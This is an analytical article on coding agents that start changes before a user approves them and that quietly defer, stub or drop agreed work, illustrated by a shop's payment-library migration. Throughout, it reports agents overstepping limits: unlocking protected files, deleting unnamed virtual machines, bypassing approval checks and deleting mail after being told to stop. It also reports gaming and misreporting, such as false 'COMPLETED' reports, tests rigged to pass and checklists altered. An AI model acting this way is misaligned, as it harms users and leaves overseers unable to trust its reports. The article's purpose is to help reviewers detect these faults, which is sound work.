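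When users only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed something in 31 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. The mock instructions for the harness told the models to make the smallest change that met the request and not to commit unless asked, but didn't mention waiting for approval. An explicit instruction to wait might have lowered these numbers.

A human check suggests that these figures are too high. A person who couldn't see the judge's verdicts reviewed ten of the runs and agreed with the judge on seven. After weighting the sample to match all 300 runs, Lim and Neo estimated a precision of 0.55, meaning the person would have confirmed only about 55% of the cases the judge flagged. The recall was 1.00, so the judge missed nothing the person considered a fault.

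All three disagreements involved agents that had edited only comments, text documents or a file of background notes. The person didn't think such edits mattered. Lim and Neo argue that the person had misread the rule, which covers any file, and they kept the strict count. The strict count is a reasonable way to measure whether agents wait, but a developer who cares only about working code should expect lower numbers. If the 55% applied equally to each model, the rates would fall to about 17, 8 and 3 in 100. This correction is rough because it relies on only ten runs.

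The read-only file case tests whether an approval covers an obstacle that nobody knew about. The user asked for the change before either side knew the file was locked, so the request didn't cover removing the lock. Without a written rule, an agent could still take the error for a broken setting to fix, which may partly explain rates of 87 to 94. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the runs with a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra dropped to zero.

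Kimi K3 still got past the protection 13 times, consistent with the "excessive proactiveness" that its maker, Moonshot AI, had reported. In one run it described the rule as a hard constraint in its reasoning, then immediately looked for a way around it. A written rule helps, then, but not every model obeys it. Qu and colleagues found a similar effect when they removed the statement of what the user consented to, which raised Claude Code's overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%.

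The low misuse rates for the colleague's login are less reassuring than they look, because in some runs the agent never came across the login.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The simulated user and the judge were both DeepSeek V4 Flash, a close relative of one of the models under test. Every session began with turns written by a Claude model, but none of the three tested models was Claude, and a model may behave differently if it detects that another model wrote the earlier turns. Each model had only one attempt per session. GPT-5.6 Terra started early in 6 of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%.

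### How a small rate adds up

Even a 6% chance of starting early becomes a problem when an agent has to stop many times. If the chance of an early start at each gate is *p* and the gates are independent, the chance of at least one early start across *n* gates is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.06 and *n* = 20, that is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%.

| Chance per gate | 5 gates | 10 gates | 20 gates |
|---|---|---|---|
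| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 3.3% (6% after the human check) | 15% | 29% | 49% |
| 6% | 27% | 46% | 71% |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 31% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |

A developer who makes the agent stop before each of the eight items would pass 20 gates during only her third job of this size. To keep the chance of any early start below 5% over 20 gates, the agent would have to fail at no more than about one gate in 390.

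These figures are only a guide, because the 6% comes from short conversations with up to three questions, not from gates where the user had told the agent to wait. The gates are probably not independent either. Tang and colleagues found that trouble in one session made trouble in the next more likely, and something similar may happen within a session.

When early starts cluster in certain runs, a run is less likely to contain any, but the bad runs contain more. Suppose one run in ten has a 42% chance of an early start at each gate and the other nine have a 2% chance. The average is still 6%, but the chance of at least one early start over 20 gates falls from 71% to about 40%. A bad run would average about eight early starts, so one early edit is a good reason to check the rest of that transcript closely.

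## Judging whether an agent put agreed work off

A reviewer looks for an early start by checking whether the user's words authorized each change. Postponed work leaves no change to examine, so the reviewer has to start from the list the user approved. For each item, the reviewer looks for working code or, if there is none, a good reason for leaving it out. The shop's developer has eight items to check, and for three of them the agent wrote only "Phase 2" in its report.

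### Testing the reason for a gap

Five questions usually settle whether the agent had good grounds for leaving an item out:

1. Was there a real obstacle that the agent could not remove with the access and instructions it had?
2. Did the agent try to do the work?
3. Does the later stage exist outside the agent's own report, with an owner and a date?
4. Did the user agree to the delay?
5. Did the agent report the gap plainly and give the reason?

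The user's agreement counts for most. If the developer decides that retries can wait until next month, the agent needs no other excuse, as long as she knew what she was agreeing to. Without her agreement, only a real obstacle justifies the gap, and the agent still has to try and to tell her. An agent that skips refunds for no reason has still avoided the work, even if it says so plainly. ("Avoided" here describes what happened to the work and implies nothing about a motive.)

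An agent's claim that it was blocked needs checking. *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, suggests asking exactly what is unavailable, what the agent tried, what it could not prove as a result, and what would let the work resume. The post describes agents that listed missing tests and migrations as "external blockers" when the agents could have written them.

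There are also limits to how far an agent should try. An agent without a password should ask for one rather than borrow a colleague's, and it should stop once it has seen enough to know it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave eight models repair tasks with planted obstacles, and the agents often carried on long after that point. When the researchers added a tool for passing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up their whole budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. However, a few agents then handed over tasks they would have completed, so a request for help doesn't prove that there was a real obstacle.

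*Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), one developer's essay, accepts the phrase "for now" when the later stage has a concrete next step, a named owner and a date. An agent can't appoint the owner, so it can only propose one and ask. A ticket in the team's task tracker is a start, but the milestone is still hypothetical if nobody has picked the ticket up.

### The five accepted reasons

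Some developers give their agents a fixed list of acceptable reasons for putting work off. The best-known list seems to be in *Feld Claude Code Configuration Guide*, which describes Feld's own setup as of April 2026. His agents must fix each problem found in code review or file a ticket that cites one of five reasons. He rejects "complicated", "risky" and "pre-existing" as reasons. An earlier version of the rule let agents file a ticket for anything that would take more than two minutes, and Feld found that this encouraged them to rationalise putting work off.

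The examples here apply his reasons to the payment library:

| Reason | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data or access | The agent has no login for the live customer records | The agent needs a test account and never asks for one |
| Missing dependency | The new library's refund module is not out yet | The module is out, but the agent has not installed it |
| Open design decision | The developer must decide whether customers re-enter their cards, and she is away | She is there and could decide in one reply |
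| Much larger scope | Refunds turn out to run through a separate accounting system | Refunds take four files instead of two |
| Unreachable repository | The refund page belongs to another team, whose code the agent cannot open | The code is in a folder the agent has not read |

Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* credits the list to Feld but adds a threshold that Feld's list doesn't have, counting scope as larger if it involves more than ten files or more than two systems. The threshold may suit a single bug, but replacing a payment library could easily involve more than ten files from the start, so an agent could use it to excuse putting off most of the plan.

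Feld wrote his rule for problems found during review, which the developer may not have agreed to fix. Here the developer had already approved refunds, so the agent needed at least as good a reason to leave them out as the rule requires. The list also covers only the obstacle, and not how the agent handled it. An agent could truthfully cite a missing login but have failed to ask for it, or have mentioned the missing work only at the end of an upbeat report.

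### Where to look for each form

Deferral takes several forms, and the signs differ between the plan (or the agent's running to-do list), the code and the final report. In the shop they might look like this:

| Form | In the plan | In the code | In the final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later stage | A "Phase 2" nobody asked for | No new refund code | "Refunds will follow in Phase 2" |
| Stub | "Basic refund support" | A refund function that only raises an error | "Refund structure in place" |
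| Disowned fault | "Existing bugs are out of scope" | A webhook test that the agent has switched off | "One pre-existing failure, unrelated" |
| Early stop | A break after item 3 | Charges and webhooks, then nothing | "This is a good stopping point" |
| Needless question | "Check in before refunds" | The same | "Shall I continue with refunds?" |
| Human timescale | "Retries: one to two weeks" | No retry code | "Retries need a dedicated sprint" |
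| Silent omission | Seven items instead of eight | No retry code | "The replacement is complete" |

### Work moved to a later stage

The developer in O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why* was working on version 1.5.6 of an open-source bug-finding tool and had told the agent that every outstanding fix had to go into that version. The agent still listed some items under "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7", although there was no plan for a version 1.5.7. In the same message, it correctly restated the developer's rule against deferrals.

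A search of about six weeks of chats found more than a dozen such cases. In one, the agent had put off 11 of 15 findings from a code review. These counts are anecdotal, since they come from one developer's history and the agent itself did the searching. But the cases show that an agent can put off work even when the instruction is visible to it, so forgetting the instruction can't explain every case.

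Another time, the agent wrote that it would defer two problems unless the developer wanted them fixed now, but marked both as "deferred to v1.5.8" before the developer could answer. This is the same fault as asking for permission and acting in one message. A reviewer who finds a question about postponing work should check that the user answered it before the agent changed the list.

An agent sometimes puts part of the work off until the next pull request. The blogger yunjeongiya, who runs 16 Claude Code sessions in parallel, quotes a message from one of them: "This part can be handled in the next PR." Splitting the work this way can be sensible, provided the user agrees to it.

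### Stubs and TODO comments

Stubs are the easiest form to search for because many contain words such as "TODO" or "not implemented", but the search will miss some. The labelling rules in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* count a function that always returns the same value as incomplete only if it also has placeholder wording, since programmers sometimes intend a fixed value. A refund function with no placeholder wording that always returns "success" and never sends any money would not be counted as incomplete. It would also do more harm than one that raises an error, because customers would be told their money was on its way.

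In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "lazy", and the developer of Aider, an open-source coding tool, built a test for stubs (comments left in place of code). Models have changed so much since then that the test's results don't show how today's agents behave.

*Decalage* (2026) found that about 28% of the functions written by small language models were stubs. Most had empty bodies, and some had a comment such as "in a real implementation" where the logic should have been. OpenCoder's share was between 41% and 49% under one of the prompts. These models were much weaker than the ones people usually trust with a payment library, and at most 22% of their assembled files compiled. Many of the stubs may therefore reflect inability, so the 28% doesn't show how often a capable agent puts work off.

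Research on "self-admitted technical debt", meaning comments in which programmers concede that code is unfinished or needs repair, is also easy to misread. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 such comments that mention AI tools. Seventeen (21%) put off a requirement and another 17 put off testing, as in "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". The comments record what developers still had to do with code an AI tool had given them. Because every comment in the sample admitted some debt, these shares don't measure how often agents leave work undone. yunjeongiya misreads them as rates for AI-written code.

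*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a larger analysis that yunjeongiya summarises, covers about 300,000 commits written by AI tools. Depending on the tool, 15% to 29.1% of the commits introduced at least one quality issue, and 22.7% of the issues were still there at the last check. Quality issues include much more than postponed work, so these figures don't measure how often agents put work off either.

The shop's refunds could wait a long time in a TODO comment, judging by how long people's own TODOs last. yunjeongiya cites a 2017 study of five Java projects by Maldonado and colleagues, in which technical debt that developers admitted in comments lasted a median of 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. Between 20% and 50% of it disappeared only because someone removed the surrounding code.

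### A project with its middle missing

Mann's *The Agentic Harness Problem* gives the clearest account of stubs in a project that looked finished. He gave a team of agents a detailed specification for an animated demonstration of threshold signing, in which several parties sign a message together without any of them holding the whole key. The agents built the opening scenes, which show how the parties create the key, and some polished bonus scenes comparing a different method. They left scenes 5 to 11, which were meant to show the signing itself, as stubs.

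Two later scenes existed, but viewers could not reach them because the program treated scenes 5 to 14 as one block of placeholders. To a viewer, half of the 20 scenes were missing. Worse, the signing function used only one party's key, which defeats the purpose of threshold signing. A code comment called this "simplified signing for demonstration". The tests passed because they checked for the broken behaviour.

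The answers to most of the five questions count against the agents. Mann mentions no obstacle or agreement to wait, and the only admission of the signing shortcut he describes is the code comment. The signing scenes did have a later stage, a milestone of their own with the highest priority, but nobody had checked that any agent was assigned to it. If none was, the individual agents may have finished everything they were given, and the fault lies with whoever divided up the work. Mann blames the process around the agents. When several agents share a job, a reviewer should therefore check which agent, if any, was given each item before deciding that an agent avoided it.

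### Faults called pre-existing or out of scope

When an agent leaves an old bug unfixed, the bug's age matters less than whether an approved item depends on the repair. If the agent finds a bug in the shop's newsletter sign-up, it should report the bug and leave it, because nobody authorised a repair. But if webhooks can't work until someone fixes a bug in how the shop records cleared payments, that repair is part of item 3, however old the bug is. The developer can check a bug's age by running the failing test on the version from before the agent's first edit.

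Knowledge Space recommends telling agents to fix every bug they encounter in the same session. Agents then can't use "pre-existing" as an excuse for leaving a bug unfixed, but the instruction also gives them much wider permission to make changes, which a developer worried about overeager changes probably won't want.

The main count of such excuses comes from a script that searched Claude Code's messages for suspicious phrases. Knowledge Space reports that it found 173 matches in 17 days. These include 73 for denying responsibility for a fault ("existing issue"), 40 for asking permission ("should I continue?"), 18 for stopping early ("good stopping point"), 14 for calling something a known limitation or future work, and 4 for blaming the length of the session. The other 24 matches are unexplained.

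TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* describes what appears to be the same log, from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. Her analysis covered over 6,800 sessions, and hits rose from zero in early March 2026 to about ten a day. The zero is informative only if the script was already running in early March. A phrase search also can't separate excuses from fair statements, since some faults are old and some questions do need an answer.

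The timing of Laurenzo's log is also a problem, because the log may record a bad few weeks for one product more than a lasting habit of coding agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort on 4 March, one of three changes that together made results worse. Anthropic said another of the three, a change to the product's instructions, had hurt coding quality, and reversed it on 20 April.

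Agents can also narrow the work without using any of these phrases. MacIver (2026) requires tests to run every line of his code, and reports that Claude still often decides something is too hard to test and tries to exclude it from the requirement. The final coverage figure can then be 100% even though the hard part is untested. A reviewer should compare the definition of "done" at the end of a run with the one the user approved.

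### Stopping early and asking to continue

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build whole code projects from written descriptions, separates two ways of not finishing. In "early termination", the agent declares the task done within 100 rounds of work. In "non-finish", it never declares the task done, because it stops to wait for the user or runs out of time. Qwen3-Thinking terminated early on 49.0% of the 104 tasks. GPT-5 terminated early on 13.4%, but on 84.5% it never declared the task done.

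The cut-off of 100 rounds would also catch an agent that worked quickly and got everything right. The non-finish rate combines waiting with running out of time, so it can't show how many of GPT-5's stops were needless questions. The results for these 2025 models are also weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark does show that a low rate of stopping early can occur alongside a very high rate of never finishing, so a reviewer should look for both.

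An agent must ask before continuing at an approval gate. Once the developer has approved all eight items, though, asking "Shall I continue with refunds?" makes her repeat her decision. If she is at lunch, the work stops until she comes back. According to the built-in instruction that Milco found in Claude Code, such questions "will block the work", and the agent should pause only for destructive actions and real changes of scope. By that standard, the shop's agent should have started on refunds without asking.

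A plan that estimates work in human working time can make a delay look reasonable. An estimate of "one to two weeks" for retries may be fair for a busy programmer, but it's a poor reason for an agent that wrote the charge code in twenty minutes to put them off. Dudek, in *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, reports that agents produced 32,000 lines of code for one of his projects in eight days. An agent can't shorten some waits, such as a week for the payment company to approve a new account. In that case, the report should name the company and the expected date.

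### Items dropped without mention

Postponed work is hardest to notice when the agent drops an item without mentioning it. In Dudek's project, the agent marked all ten phases "COMPLETED" when it had written only 68% of the planned end-to-end tests, which check the program from the user's side. Only 13% of background jobs had retry logic, and 32% of the entry points for outside requests checked their input. The missing tests are clear omissions because the planned tests were on a list. The other two figures are harder to interpret, because not every job necessarily needed retry logic and not every entry point necessarily needed input checks.

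The agent's to-do list can itself be incomplete. Earlier in the same project, the agent had listed 261 test cases from the specification and said the job was done. When Dudek told it to check its list, it found 117 more, so the first list had contained about 69% of the cases known by then. A second check found further gaps. These figures come from one developer, but they are a good reason to compare the result with the original request as well as the agent's list.

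When an agent has done a lot of real work, missing parts can be hard to notice. *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* describes an agent that was working on one part of a larger job. It wrote 2,700 lines of new code and reported "substantial progress", about 80% complete. The developer almost committed the code, then compared it with the request and found that the control panel, the code to connect incoming requests to the new features, and one of the test files were missing. Two other agents in the same round had sent back similar reports with similar gaps.

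Passing tests also don't mean that the agent delivered what the user wanted. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Of roughly 340 misleading claims in the study, 110 overstated how complete the work was. Because the total includes only misleading claims, these figures don't show how common such overstatement is across all reports.

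### The eight items one by one

The shop's developer now compares her approved list with the code and the transcript. She tries each feature herself, and if one is missing, she looks for any attempt to build it.

| Item | What she finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new library | It installs cleanly | Done |
| 2. Charges | A test payment goes through | Done |
| 3. Webhooks | A test message updates the order | Done |
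| 4. Refunds | No new code and no attempt | Avoided |
| 5. Retries | A TODO comment and no attempt | Avoided |
| 6. Data migration | A finished script, but the agent had no login for the live database | Deferred for a real obstacle |
| 7. Tests | They pass for charges and webhooks | Done for the code that exists |
| 8. Remove the old library | It is gone, and the old refund code with it | Done |

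The agent finished five of the eight items. It lacked the access to finish the data migration, which leaves seven it could have done. It avoided two of those seven, or 29%. If she decides that the missing tests for refunds and retries make item 7 incomplete too, the figure rises to three of seven, or 43%.

The agent handled even the data migration badly. The obstacle was real, and the transcript shows that the agent tried to connect. But it never asked for a login, and it wrote "Phase 2" in its report without giving the reason. The developer could have supplied the login or run the script herself that afternoon.

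The agent might argue that refunds had to wait for the migration because the records of earlier payments were still in the old format. That would explain a delay in refunding those payments, but the agent could still have written the code to refund new payments and tried it on the payment company's test system. For retries, it might say that nobody had decided how many times to try a failed charge, but it never asked.

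The 29% figure weights the two avoided items equally, but refunds matter more than retries. Without retries, the shop loses an occasional sale, whereas without refunds it can't give customers their money back. Counting finished items can even give the worse choice a higher score. If the agent had kept the old library until the new refunds worked, it would have finished only four items, but the shop could still have paid refunds.

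## Why agents do both

The shop's agent started work before approval and also put off the agreed refund code. Neither eagerness nor laziness alone would explain both faults. An explanation has to cover both or allow that two separate causes happened to coincide in one run. The main possible causes are the way companies train models, the loss of instructions in long sessions, and conflicting instructions. Most of the evidence is indirect, because companies publish little about how they reward models during training.

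### Training that pays for pressing on

Companies train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automated tests. If nobody answers questions during training, an attempt that stops to ask for approval fails the tests, while an attempt that guesses sometimes passes.

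Asking may not improve a model's score, even when a simulated user can answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds 60% of the time when it guesses what the user wants and 90% when it asks first, and that each success earns one point. Asking raises its expected score only if the grader deducts less than 0.3 points for the interruption. A better model that guesses right 85% of the time has less reason to ask, because the limit drops to 0.05 points. A grader could also deduct points for unauthorised changes, which would reverse the result.

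*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of that model, attributes the model's "excessive proactiveness" to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. When Kimi K3 runs into a small problem or an unclear request, it may make decisions the user didn't expect. Moonshot knows how it trained the model, so its explanation deserves some weight, but the announcement doesn't compare Kimi K3 with a version trained differently.

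Lim and Neo confirmed the behaviour but did not test its cause. Kimi K3 was the model most likely to treat a question as an order, but the three models' average scores for overeagerness were close (1.53, 1.50 and 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 10). Scores varied more between scenarios than between models, so training is at most part of the explanation.

Kimi K3 may also have been at a disadvantage because it had to continue sessions begun by a Claude model. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output can become very unstable when it takes over from another model.

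### What OpenAI found in GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model family, compares its strongest member, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI had both models continue unfinished sessions from its own coding work, starting from the same points, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol more often reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The absolute rates were low, and OpenAI saw nothing at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan.

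Both models started from the same points, so a difference in their tasks can't explain the result. OpenAI says misbehaviour in coding generally comes from the model's eagerness to finish and from its treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that the increase comes partly from GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't confirmed.

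In one of OpenAI's examples, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. It couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. Persistence may explain why it carried on when the names didn't match, and a permissive reading of the authorisation may explain why it treated the other machines as covered.

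Lim and Neo describe a similar run by GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the family. It worked out that someone had locked a file on purpose, but unlocked it anyway as if repairing a fault. It then continued for sixty messages without telling the user it had unlocked the file.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model restraint, though the evidence here covers only one kind of overreach, overwriting users' changes. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautionary instructions to prevent this, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid it without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing the task without overwriting any changes.

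### What Anthropic found in the Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic also found signs in the model's internal activity that it registers these actions as transgressive while taking them. In such cases, the model probably did not simply misunderstand the limits.

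According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an outside summary of the card, Anthropic screened 886 internal coding sessions and counted 9 cases of bypassed restrictions and 16 false claims that work was finished or checked. In one session, a change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Mythos 5 tried to list the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check blocked it. The model had saved this trick in its memory files during earlier work. An agent can therefore carry a bad habit between sessions without further training.

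Later figures are much lower, but they don't show that the problem shrank. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and gives a similar rate for Mythos 5.1. A completion is a single model output, and one session can contain hundreds. The search of the 886 sessions also covered a wider range of mistakes.

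In both later reports, Anthropic judged that the actions served the user's task and not some goal the model had of its own. This fits overeagerness better than sabotage, but it doesn't explain why the model chose forbidden methods.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily overreach more. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises an Anthropic test of destructive actions in which the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. But Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's greater skill made it better at working around restrictions, so its rarer failures could be harder to contain.

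### Less laziness and more overreach in GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model had improved on "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task, but had become worse about pressing on without asking permission. It could also use outside tools when that was unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done.

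Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that there is "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI has not established that fixing the model's laziness caused the overreach, and Digital Trends reports that the company still plans to investigate what went wrong. A new version of a model usually differs from the last in many ways, so another change could be responsible.

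This laziness may not quite match the shop's problem either. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The shop's agent never tried to write the refund code, so it had no chance to find out whether the work was hard.

### "Later" in human code and plans

Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict text from a collection that includes public code and documents. Human teams often divide a large replacement into phases because they have few staff or need to protect a release. A model can learn to write "Phase 2" even when neither reason applies.

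yunjeongiya collects studies showing how common postponed work is in human code. Potdar and Shihab (2014) examined four large projects and found comments admitting to temporary or unfinished code in 2.4% to 31% of files. Experienced developers wrote more of them, and time pressure made no clear difference. A 2024 study by Wang and colleagues rated 46.7% of 2,863 TODO comments as vague or otherwise poor. Models have therefore seen plenty of unfinished work with no clear plan for completing it.

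This shows that models had something to imitate, but not that imitation makes them postpone work. yunjeongiya found no good baseline for comparing how often AI and people defer work, and no measurement to support the claim that public writing about software mostly favours shipping quickly. The agent may have written "Phase 2" because people do, but imitation doesn't explain why it finished webhooks and left out refunds.

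Researchers could test this directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes these comments and phased plans, then comparing how much agreed work each leaves undone.

### Graders who see the report but miss the gap

Companies also train models on preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare two answers, and training favours the kind they choose. A grader who reads "the replacement is complete" and sees a working checkout may never test whether refunds work. If they don't test this, training rewards a confident report of partial work as much as a finished job.

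Some experiments support parts of this account. yunjeongiya cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In another Anthropic study, models that had learned to flatter went on to alter a checklist to hide an unfinished task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described an agent that couldn't repair a piece of code and instead made the code return the answer the test expected. In its reasoning, the agent called this fix "temporary", but never replaced it.

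None of these studies shows that preference training rewards doing less of the job, as yunjeongiya acknowledges. The models they used are old, and the preference studies mostly looked at written answers, which a grader can't test by running them.

yunjeongiya also argues that reviewers notice unrequested changes more readily than missing work, so training should teach a model to do too little. That could explain the missing refunds, but it predicts the opposite of the three early edits. Different graders may push in different directions. Automated tests reward an agent for pressing on, and they won't catch missing refunds unless someone has written a test for them.

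Preference graders may also discourage questions. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), cited by yunjeongiya, found that graders marked models down for asking for clarification when a request was ambiguous. The study covered general tasks, so it's only weak evidence about coding.

A model may also learn to think about the grader. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, both in training and in tests, especially when a coding task was impossible. This was very rare in simulated ordinary use. Still, a model can keep a habit that graders rewarded even when it doesn't mention graders in its reasoning.

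### Instructions that fade in a long session

*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, gives the clearest example of a lost instruction. It quotes messages from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, about letting an open-source agent called OpenClaw work on her real email in February 2026. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

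Her real inbox was much bigger. The system seems to have dropped the rule when it condensed the material, and the agent began deleting mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

If the rule did disappear, that would explain the error, because the model would have seen a request to clear out an inbox and no instruction to wait. The evidence is only circumstantial, though, since the real inbox may have differed from the test one in more than size. If the summary survives, checking it would show whether the rule was missing. A missing rule also wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after the user told it to stop.

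Lost text probably doesn't explain what the agent did in the shop's run. It made its early edits a few messages after the developer told it to wait, well before the conversation was likely to have been summarized. Hours later it named refunds, retries and data migration in its report, so it hadn't lost those items from the list either.

Models can also stop following an instruction that they can still read. yunjeongiya cites Gamage (2026), who ran 4,416 trials on 12 models. Compliance with instructions not to do something fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. yunjeongiya uses this result to help explain why agents leave work undone, but it fits early starts better, because an agent that starts early breaks a prohibition such as "change nothing", while one that leaves work undone fails to follow an order such as "write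 the refund code". The result comes from a single preprint, and coding sessions may differ from its trials.

Even a saved instruction may not help if the agent doesn't look it up in time. In one session described in *Mythos 5 Failure Log*, the model built its own screenshot tool and used it while the user was in a video meeting. It checked its memory only later and found the user's preferred method, which worked the first time.

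Agents may also stop early when they believe they are running out of context or budget. There is little evidence for this. The phrase search of Claude Code's messages found few excuses about session length, and a stated reason may not be the real one. A better test would be to give an agent the same half-finished job many times with the same actual budget, but tell it that 10% is left in some runs and 90% in others. If it left more items undone when told 10%, the belief itself would be a cause.

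### "Keep going" and "ask first"

An agent receives instructions from the maker of its harness as well as from the user. The maker's instructions are usually in a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. An instruction to keep going until the work is finished suits a job that runs overnight, but not a developer who wants to see a plan first.

OpenAI observed that GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach could be more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. It gave no figures, but a user can easily check this by running the same task with and without the line about persistence.

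If an application needs an agent to stay within clear boundaries, Moonshot recommends putting explicit constraints in the system prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents. OpenAI likewise uses the system message to tell its models when to ask for confirmation while they operate a computer.

A model may therefore be given both "keep going" and "ask first" instructions before it starts. The two don't have to conflict, since "keep going" can mean continuing with whatever the user has approved. But a model that treats everything not forbidden as allowed is likely to read "keep going" as permission for work the user hasn't approved. The passage Milco found in Claude Code makes that reading even more likely, because it tells the agent that the user can't answer questions during a task.

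OpenAI has a test for agents that avoid work by asking for permission they don't need. Such agents are a nuisance, but a company that trained hard against the habit might also end up with agents that ask fewer of the questions a user wants.

Conflicting instructions are one of many triggers. According to SmarterArticles, Zhang and colleagues identified fourteen, five in the instructions and nine in the agent's surroundings, such as a tempting item just outside the task. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authorisation in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions. The researchers found no consistent effect of reasoning effort, which gives little support to OpenAI's suspicion about the highest reasoning settings.

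### Why an apology doesn't reveal the cause

When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." The reply isn't good evidence that the agent disobeyed deliberately, because her question had just put the rule back into the conversation. If the rule had dropped out earlier, the agent couldn't have remembered it while deleting her mail.

A model writes an apology as it writes any other reply, based on the text in its context. It can reread its actions in the transcript, but the reasons for them may not be there. If the user is upset and the transcript shows deleted mail, the model is likely to confess, whatever caused the deletion. Training that favours agreeable answers makes a confession even more likely.

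Mythos 5 gave some unusually polished explanations of its own failures. In one case, it used the word "indeterminate" when reporting a security flaw, although it had done nothing in the session it set up to investigate. When the user challenged it, the model wrote that the word "was doing dishonest work". *Mythos 5 Failure Log* praises the precision of this self-diagnosis. The model's admission that the session contained no activity is useful because anyone can check it in the log. Its remark about the word describes the false sentence well but doesn't explain why the model wrote it.

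The model's self-criticism didn't reliably prevent repeats either. In one of the six patterns in the 886 sessions, the model repeated a mistake even though it had the correction in its memory or the user had pointed out the mistake repeatedly. Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 often asks people to check its accounts of itself against evidence of its internal states, and it makes sense to check its apologies too.

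Reasoning written before an action is better evidence of why an agent acted than an explanation given after the user complains, because the complaint can't have influenced it. OpenAI found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning detected problems much better than monitors with access only to its actions. But reasoning can also be misleading. In the few cases where GPT-5.6 Sol still promised to do later work it had no means of doing, its reasoning often included a plan to avoid such promises, but its final answer made one anyway.

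The best evidence for why the agent deleted Yue's email would come from rerunning the same job with and without her rule in the summary. If the agent waited for approval every time it had the rule and deleted mail when it didn't, the missing rule would explain the deletions, and there would be no need to rely on the agent's own explanation.

### Whether the two faults share a cause

There are at least three possible explanations. Starting early and putting work off could be too much and too little of the same tendency to press on, so that reducing one increases the other. They could come from separate gaps in grading, because a grader may check neither whether the agent had permission nor whether it finished every item. Or both could come from a general disregard for what the user agreed to.

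GPT-6.1 Astra fits the first possibility best, since it gave up less and overstepped more. GPT-5.6 Sol partly fits it too. Compared with GPT-5.5, it overreached more in coding but promised later work much less often, and it misrepresented finished work about 30% less in simulated ChatGPT conversations. These results come from different kinds of task, though.

Zhang and colleagues, however, found no correlation between completing tasks and exceeding authorisation across 24 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. If a single tendency to press on drove both, the agents that finished more should also have overstepped more. But the study's measure of completion was lenient, so it could have missed a good deal of postponed work.

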